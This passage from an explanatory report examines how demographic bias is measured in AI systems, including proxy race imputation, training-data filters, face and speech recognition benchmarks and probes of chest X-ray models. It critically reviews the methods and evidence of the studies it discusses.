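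Many auditors then assign each person to the most likely group, which in this example would be wrong 35% of the time. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested the consequences on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The version of the method it used, which also uses first names, labelled 65% of the Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

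Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area. They then compared the premium gaps between racial groups using reported and imputed race:

| Gap between Black and white voters | Monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Using reported race | $2.66 |
| Expected from mixing the groups alone | $1.71 |
| Using imputed race | $3.42 |

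The errors in imputed race widened the measured gap in insurance prices because they depended on where people lived. The method tends to assign people to the group that predominates in their area, so imputed race partly measured differences between areas, and insurance prices vary by area. This effect outweighed the shrinkage expected from mislabelling, in which white voters labelled as Black lower the average for the "Black" group and Black voters labelled as white raise the average for the "white" group.

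For Asian voters, the gap instead shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. An auditor therefore cannot assume that imputed race gives a cautious estimate. The distortion may be smaller in other settings, since premiums in this dataset varied only with area, age and gender, while real premiums also depend on each driver's record and car.

### What filters remove from training text

The datasets used to train language models rarely label writers by group, but developers' decisions about which text to keep still affect groups differently. Most developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and use automatic filters to remove text they consider offensive or low-quality.

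C4, an influential training dataset, excluded any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used a dialect classifier to estimate which pages the list had removed:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
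| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Many of the excluded pages were harmless. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual material, and other clusters covered medicine, law and politics.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on 12 training datasets. African American English made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of them, and 0.0009% in a strictly filtered educational dataset. Of the 16 newer filters they ran on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English.

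The classifier is a weak point in both studies. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check a sample of the C4 pages it had identified as being in the dialect. Even among texts classified with at least 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. African American English may therefore be rarer in the training data than the measured shares suggest. The 42% removal rate also includes text that only resembles the dialect, so the loss of everyday writing in it could be larger or smaller.

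Keeping more of these pages would not necessarily represent speakers of the dialect well, because the annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts containing its features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

Filters also affect text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students reviewed a sample and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which automatic systems disagreed.

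Class can enter in the same way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Developers may have less reason to filter so strictly in future, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtered text loses its advantage as models grow.

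### Should datasets label people at all?

Crawford and Paglen argue that naming a category helps make it seem real. Scheuerman and colleagues similarly criticise face databases for presenting race and gender as obvious facts about a person's appearance. Once researchers adopt a database as a standard test, they count a model as correct when it repeats the database's labels, even if a label is a disputed judgement about someone's race. Other teams then build systems to reproduce those judgements.

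The main reply is that nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard measures, such as equal approval rates, require this information, which is often missing. After removing offensive categories from its dataset, even the ImageNet team needed workers to label the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining pictures, so that users could balance the pictures by these traits.

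The two positions conflict less if developers keep labels for auditing separate from the labels a model learns to predict. Xin and colleagues discuss having a trusted third party hold people's own answers and run the comparison without giving those answers to the insurer. Scheuerman and colleagues want dataset creators to explain where their categories come from and who applied them, but they don't call for an end to labelling either.

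## Benchmark tests of systems that read faces, voices and movement

A disaggregated benchmark is a standard test whose results researchers report separately for each group. Testers collect inputs whose correct answers they know, such as pairs of photographs of the same person, and record which group each person belongs to. They run every input through one system at the same settings, without giving it the group labels. Then they count the errors for each group and, ideally, for combinations of groups, such as Black women.

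### Gender Shades

The best-known benchmark, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested gender classifiers, which are programs that label a face as female or male. Buolamwini and Gebru first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing face collection and 86.2% of another. They then built a more balanced set of 1,270 people from the official portraits of members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. Each portrait was labelled with a gender and a Fitzpatrick skin type, with types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

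They tested three companies' classifiers in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies again in 2018, for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Share misclassified | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

In the first test, the highest error rate among the systems was 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 7.1% for lighter-skinned women. Results by gender alone or skin type alone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

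The retest added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%. These error rates suggest that public criticism had pushed the three companies named earlier to improve. The retest used the same portraits as the first study, so it doesn't measure how much they improved on everyday photographs. All these scores are now out of date, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

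### Transgender and nonbinary people

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial classifiers on Instagram portraits of people who had stated their gender in a hashtag. On average, the classifiers correctly identified the gender of 98.3% of people tagged simply as women and 97.6% of those tagged simply as men, but only 87.3% of those tagged as trans women and 70.5% of those tagged as trans men.

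The score for nonbinary people was zero, and more training data could not have raised it, because a classifier that can answer only "female" or "male" is always wrong about someone who is neither. Adding a third answer would not solve the problem, because nonbinary people don't share a distinctive appearance. Two people with very similar faces can have different genders, and a program that uses only the face will misclassify at least one of them if it gives both the same answer.

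### From classifying faces to matching them

Face recognition is a different task from gender classification. In verification, a system compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a database for a match to one photograph. Both turn each face into an embedding and calculate a similarity score for each pair. A score at or above a set threshold counts as a match.

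The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. A search of N photographs gives it N chances to make this mistake. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

which is close to N × the false match rate when that product is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a casino that compares visitors with 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. If 10,000 people visit in a day, about five of them will trigger an alert. Some search algorithms don't follow this formula because they adjust scores to the database or avoid comparing every pair.

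### The American government's tests

Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in.

At a single threshold, one verification algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate was 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is over 200 times the rate for the Polish men. Both people in each pair were of the same sex and from the same country and age group.

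Error rates differ much less between groups in some algorithms than in others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, compares two algorithms in a search test. One produced false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, and for West African women about 19 times as often. With the other, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

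Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women but 27,994 Eastern European women. More photographs of similar people mean more chances of a false match. Dividing each group's rate by its size in the database reduces the gap for East Asian women to roughly 60-fold. The same correction increases the gap for West African women from 19-fold to roughly 50-fold, because the database held 10,675 of them. The gaps found in a search test on one database therefore do not predict the gaps on another.

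False negatives, where a system fails to match two photographs of the same person, vary much less between groups than false positives do. In its 2019 study, NIST found that false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates usually by a factor of less than 3. In its 2025 update, NIST still describes the false positive gaps as much larger, but adds that some developers have reduced them.

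### A test of the British police database

British police search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for possible matches to pictures of suspects. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind those searches for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among six combinations of ethnicity and gender. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender, but the analysis covered only women and men.

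The second column below gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The others give the share of searches for people who weren't in it that still returned a match.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False positives: white people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
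| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very imprecise, because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, the rates were 51.0% for Black people and 11.6% for white people. The ratio fell to about four, but the difference grew from about 5 percentage points to 39, so reporting only the ratio or only the difference could mislead.

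Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but caused more missed matches, and the miss rate also differed by group. The system found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people.

A false match mainly endangers the person whose custody photograph the search returns, and some such matches have led to wrongful arrests. The risk also depends on whose pictures the police search for. The laboratory recalculated the results as if the search photographs had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. Black people made up about 10% of those arrested from the three ethnic groups, but 25% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70.

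The police had a reason to prefer a lower threshold or a less selective system, because either one gives them more leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database also ran version 5.5 of the tested software when version 5.9 was available, and the manufacturer said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

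The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias" (Eastern Eye, *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*). But in November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm used for such searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

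### A test of live police cameras

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers ran a newer algorithm on video from 2022, in which the volunteers had walked through crowds in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. These are the rates for a watchlist of 180,000 faces:

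| Threshold | Correct matches | False positives: white people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 0.30% | 3.27% | 3.14% | 10.24% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the system produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, and the group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. Seven alerts from three people are too few to establish a gap between groups or to rule one out. At thresholds of 50 and below, the gap was statistically significant.

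Whether the false alert rate is acceptable also depends on the length of the watchlist. Police watchlists have been much shorter than 180,000, and the laboratory assumes that a list one-tenth as long produces one-tenth as many false alerts. British police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375 with a list of 18,000, which fails that standard, and about 1 in 3,750 with a list of 1,800, which meets it. The ratio between groups would be the same with both lists.

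Filming conditions also affected the results. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 84% of volunteers' walks on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly Circus session than any other, which contributed to the differences in recognition rates between ethnic groups. When groups are filmed in different lighting, a benchmark can show differences between them that are due to the lighting.

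### How images, training data and thresholds produce gaps

Poor photographs mainly cause missed matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of underexposure, which hides detail in dark skin, and overexposure, which hides it in fair skin. A camera not adjusted for very tall or short people captures their faces at an angle. A camera fixed at standing height should cause the same problem for wheelchair users, although NIST does not test this.

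False matches occur even with excellent portraits. During training, a network learns to give different people clearly different embeddings. If it has seen few faces from a group, it may not learn the features that distinguish people within that group, so strangers receive similar embeddings and high similarity scores. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data matter. NIST also blames developers' failure to train for equal false positive rates, a problem that a more diverse dataset would not fix by itself.

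The two kinds of error are not entirely separate. Grother shows that very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores for different people. British inspectors found police officers searching with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces, so results from clean test photographs may not apply to police work.

The threshold determines how differences in scores affect error rates. Suppose images of two different people rarely score above 0.6 when both are from group A, but often reach 0.7 when both are from group B. Nearly all the false matches would be in group B at a threshold of 0.65, but neither group would have many at 0.8. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

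### Speech recognition

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

(substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "please call my sister" and the system writes "please call sister now", it has deleted one word and inserted another, so the rate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from five large American companies on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when comparing identical phrases spoken by both groups, which suggests that it came from how the systems handled sound rather than from unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar.

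Speech recognition systems may also cut off people who stammer by treating a pause as the end of a command. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple had 91 people who stammer record commands and dictation. Changes to the system reduced the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9% and the number of cut-offs by 79.1%.

Dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear, varies so much that one system may not suit everyone who has it. For *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (2021), Green, MacDonald and colleagues recorded 432 people with various speech impairments. General systems had a word error rate of 31%, compared with 4.6% for models adapted to each speaker. The test used short phrases, which are easier than conversation, and each person had to record at least 300 of them. These studies all predate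 2025, so their error rates may not match those of current products.

### Wheelchairs and household objects

Jutta Treviranus, a designer, tested models meant to guide vehicles through junctions. She showed them images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit the friend. After further training on pictures of wheelchair users, they gave the same result with greater confidence, presumably because most people in those pictures moved forwards. The case involves one person and gives no detection rate, but it shows why a benchmark with a single "wheelchair user" category could miss the people most at risk.

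Household income can affect how accurately AI systems identify the objects in a home. De Vries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested commercial systems on photographs of household items from many countries. The systems made about 10% more errors on items from homes with monthly incomes under $50 than on those from homes with monthly incomes over $3,500. For example, they identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food. Objects in poorer homes may take a different form, be kept in a different place or be more dimly lit, and the overall score does not separate these causes.

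### Reading sexuality or criminality from faces

Some researchers have claimed to predict traits that a face does not visibly show. Wang and Kosinski used photographs from an American dating site in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018). Given one picture each of a gay man and a straight man, their classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.81.

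That result is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay, and a classifier with a similar AUROC correctly flags 73% of them but also wrongly flags 27% of the other 950. It would flag about 37 gay men and 257 straight men, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might shape both faces and sexuality. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed on average in their use of make-up, glasses and facial hair. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about grooming, were enough to pick the lesbian from a pair of women 70% of the time. Camera angle could also explain differences in apparent face shape, since a photograph taken from below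 enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead.

The source of the photographs is an even greater problem in *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (2016). Wu and Zhang reported 89.5% accuracy in separating convicted Chinese men from others, but the convicts' pictures came from the police and the others from the internet. A classifier could score well by detecting differences in expression, clothing or image processing between the two sources. Convictions, like arrest records, can also introduce label bias. To separate facial anatomy from these other explanations, researchers would at least have to photograph both groups with the same camera, pose, expression and grooming, which neither study did.

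## Probing medical-image models: does encoding race or sex cause unequal results?

Models that read chest X-rays make different errors for different groups, even though X-rays show neither skin nor facial features and radiologists have generally assumed that they do not reveal a patient's race. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that such models missed disease more often in patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. This error, called underdiagnosis, can delay treatment.

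Perhaps the models perform unequally across groups because they recognise race or sex in the image and use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. This explanation needs separate evidence that the models use the race or sex information they encode, and that this use causes the gap between groups.

### Recovering race from scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. They used three large collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta) and smaller collections of other scans. The networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays worked almost as well on another's.

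The networks might have detected something else that differs between racial groups, such as body weight or disease. To check, the team tried to predict race from such facts alone, without the images:

| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

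The networks also recognised race among patients of similar body-mass index and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Black people have denser bones on average, but the networks still identified Black patients with an AUROC of about 0.95 when the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears, were clipped. Some bone may have remained visible after this.

However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUROC of only 0.75. Patterns of disease may therefore contribute more than the recorded labels suggest, or the network may have had fewer images to learn from.

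The team then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. After strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels made little difference, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than guessing. Adding noise lowered AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. With only one-ninth of an image, the networks usually predicted race almost as well as with the whole.

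These tests rule out a single local cue, such as a hospital's marker in one corner, but they do not identify the signal. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but their experiments could not show this because they included no new measurements of gaps between groups.

### Signals from the imaging process

Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take X-rays. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the rays pass from back to front. Staff often X-ray bedridden patients from front to back with a portable machine, which makes the heart look larger. If patients from one group are more often too ill to stand, the direction of the X-ray helps predict the group. Exposure and image-processing software also change an image's brightness and contrast. A model given only the number of pixels of each shade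 of grey, without their positions, can predict race moderately well.

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that imaging practices explained their results. In two of the collections, patients were X-rayed in the same places under the same procedures, and networks trained on images from a single machine still recognised race. However, staff can use different views and settings on the same machine, so the single-machine test does not rule these out as an explanation.

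In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on William Lotter's 2024 finding that acquisition settings influence how well models recognise race. They trained a network to predict race from X-rays, then selected the images it classified as white or Asian with more than 95% confidence. A system of AI models described possible differences between the two sets and scored each description against all the images. The "white" set showed more medical devices, such as implanted ports for drugs. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the "Asian" set stressed normal findings, compared with none for the "white" set.

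Shen and colleagues' conclusion that race prediction relies largely on non-biological cues goes further than their evidence supports. Their system can find only differences it can put into words, and in a test with known answers it ranked the correct difference first 47% of the time. They also did not remove the devices to see whether the network still recognised race. Together, the studies suggest that the imaging process carries some information about race, but they do not show how much.

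### What a probe can prove

Researchers trained the networks in these experiments to predict race. To find out whether a model trained only to detect disease also encodes race, researchers freeze its weights and train a probe to predict race from its embeddings of X-rays. A high AUROC on new patients shows that the embeddings contain information about race, but not that the disease model uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the probe learns its own weights for the numbers in the embedding, and these can differ completely from the weights that produce the diagnosis.

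Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x and y. The disease score is x + y, while the probe predicts race from x − y. Three patients have these embeddings:

| x | y | Disease score (x + y) | Race score (x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The probe and the disease score use the same two numbers. The probe can tell the patients apart, but their disease scores are identical, so the information about race has no effect on the diagnosis.

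### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, varying the training method and its settings. They trained each model to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or to classify whether the X-ray was normal. They then probed the frozen embeddings for age, race and sex, and measured gaps in underdiagnosis between groups.

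Models that encoded a patient's age, race or sex more strongly tended to have larger gaps in performance between groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the correlation was 0.82 for age when models judged whether X-rays were normal, 0.71 for race when they detected fluid, and 0.59 for sex when they detected collapsed lungs. This does not establish that encoding caused the gaps, because a training setting that strengthens encoding may also widen the gaps in some other way.

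The team also tried to correct the models during training. One method gives more weight to the group with the worst results. Another trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and penalises the main model when the prediction is right. When ordinary models were used to detect enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Both methods could close this gap with little change in AUROC. The first method does not target encoding, so a model's gap can shrink without removing group information.

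The corrections had a drawback. Among models that judged whether X-rays were normal, those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also did better elsewhere, but models with smaller gaps in Boston did not reliably have smaller gaps elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals. In 3 others, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

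Moving a model to a new hospital can widen the gap between its error rates for women and men. At Stanford, one model wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On images from a Boston hospital, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Measuring encoding was still useful for choosing a model. Across 42 settings, the models that encoded the least about an attribute had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. Training against the second network also gave the smallest average gaps at other hospitals. This is the study's best evidence that discouraging encoding can help, although such training may also change other features of the embedding.

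### A comparison with radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CheXzero, a foundation model (one trained on broad data for use in many tasks). CheXzero learned by matching X-rays to radiologists' written reports, without separate disease labels. On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, it detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists did, or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did.

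The comparison uses few patients. If the 666 images have the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 are of Black patients, and fewer are of Black patients with any one condition. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but they appear to come from comparing repeated resamples of the same images, which would greatly overstate the certainty.

In a second test, three other radiologists guessed the sex, age and race of patients from 480 MIMIC-CXR X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. A probe of CheXzero's embeddings identified female patients with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUROC of 0.94, and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78.

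Yang and colleagues suggest that this encoding might drive the model's underdiagnosis. Their results for sex are evidence against a simple version of that idea. The radiologists in the second test could often recognise sex, so those in the first probably could too, yet the first group's diagnoses showed smaller gaps between women and men than the model's did.

### Removing an attribute from the embedding

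Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used the same embeddings to measure how strongly patient attributes were encoded, how much classifiers used them, and how much results differed between groups. They took 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR and tested 24 attributes, including 20 illnesses from the patients' records. They computed the embeddings with six frozen models that had not been trained on these X-rays, then used simple classifiers to detect ten findings from the embeddings.

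To measure how much the classifier used the attribute, the team used a straight-line formula to predict each number in the embedding from the attribute, then subtracted the prediction. For example, if a number averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, the procedure subtracts 0.5 from every woman's value and adds 0.5 to every man's. The team then retrained the classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

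| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied most on heart failure, although the models encoded it less strongly than sex or race. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, so its signs overlap with the findings that the classifiers looked for. Sex is easy to detect from an X-ray but is only weakly associated with most of those findings. Across all the attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in the losses.

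Kim and colleagues then compared AUROC across four racial groups. The gap between the highest and lowest averaged 0.069, which is 30 to 75 times the loss from removing race, depending on the model. That ratio compares two different quantities, so measuring the gap again after removal is more informative. Removing race narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and a related heart condition widened it to 0.079.

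The procedure removes only linear information. Suppose another number in the embedding is always 0 for men, but −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Both sexes average 0, so the procedure subtracts nothing, even though every patient's sex can be read from the number. After the removal, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91.

The classifiers in the study were linear, so they could not exploit such patterns directly. A hospital's system might exploit them, because developers often retrain the whole network for a task instead of freezing it. When Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear removal method on five attributes, removing sex and race still had the smallest effects, though not quite zero.

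Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, tested whether diagnostic models use the patient's race. Their system generates a version of the same X-ray as if the patient's race were different, then checks whether the diagnosis changes. In artificial tests, it flagged 96.1% of biased models, but also 22.0% of fair ones. The method assumes that a model can separate race from everything else in the image, which is a demanding assumption because Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the signal for race. If the generated image also differs in apparent age or illness, a changed diagnosis does not show that the diagnostic model used race.

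### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Even if a model performs equally well for every group, chance will produce a gap between the highest and lowest measured group AUROCs. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled patients to estimate how large a gap to expect. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, made by combining nine frozen networks with classifiers for 13 findings. Each model used one decision threshold for all patients.

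No model had a statistically significant racial gap in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046. Much of the 0.069 gap that Kim and colleagues found in the same collection could therefore also be due to chance, although the two teams grouped patients differently.

In MIMIC-CXR, 107 models had a significant racial gap in false positive rates, compared with 54 in CheXpert. The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in CheXpert it was 6.

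A shift in scores can produce this combination. Suppose a model scores X-rays from 0 to 100 and classifies scores of 50 or more as positive. The scores in each row below follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and every score in group B is 5 points higher than its counterpart in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 40 | 45 |
| Average score with the finding | 60 | 65 |
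| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 37% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 84% |

The model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold causes more false alarms in group B and more missed cases in group A. A threshold of 55 for group B would make the rates equal.

Real patients showed a similar trade-off between false positives and missed findings. Among people under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, but the models detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. An auditor who looked only at false positives would think that the models favoured Hispanic patients. But the racial gaps in detection were not statistically significant at either hospital, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the gaps in false positives.

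Even without significant AUROC gaps, the models may rank patients better in some groups than in others. When Lotfinia and colleagues added noise to one group's scores, creating a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, their test detected it only 25% of the time. When the gap was 0.078, the test detected it 64% of the time.

Pooling data from different hospitals can also create misleading racial gaps. In the pooled data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so part of the apparent racial gap came from differences between the hospitals.

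Insurance type is a rough stand-in for class. Within hospitals, 116 models had significant gaps in false positive rate between patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance. The number fell to 18 when only people in the same age band were compared, because Medicare patients are much older.

### What could shift the scores?

These experiments are evidence against the claim that a model treats groups unequally simply because it encodes race. A probe can detect information that a classifier doesn't use, and removing the linear information about race barely changed the classifiers' AUROC. Unequal numbers of patients in the networks' first round of training did not explain the gaps either. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and the median gap in false positive rate was 0.096, compared with 0.093 for a network with random, untrained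 weights. The final classifiers still learned from the original, unbalanced data, so the imbalance could have had an effect at that stage.

Differences between the groups in age and disease rates explain part of the gaps. In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of white patients' X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of Black patients'. A model trained to reduce errors may learn to score white patients higher for this condition if it can tell the groups apart. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance such differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

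The imaging view explains at most some of the remaining gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, view and age band, 88 of the 117 models still had significant racial gaps in false positive rate. Image exposure, errors in the disease labels and differences in how ill patients were could all contribute.

The use of race may also contribute to the unequal results. A model that added 5 points to every score in one group would be using race, yet the AUROC within each group would stay the same. Kim and colleagues' removal tests measured AUROC, so they could have missed this effect. A better test would remove race from the embeddings, keep the threshold fixed, and remeasure each group's false positive rate and sensitivity.

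## Probing language models: what text reveals and what the model holds inside

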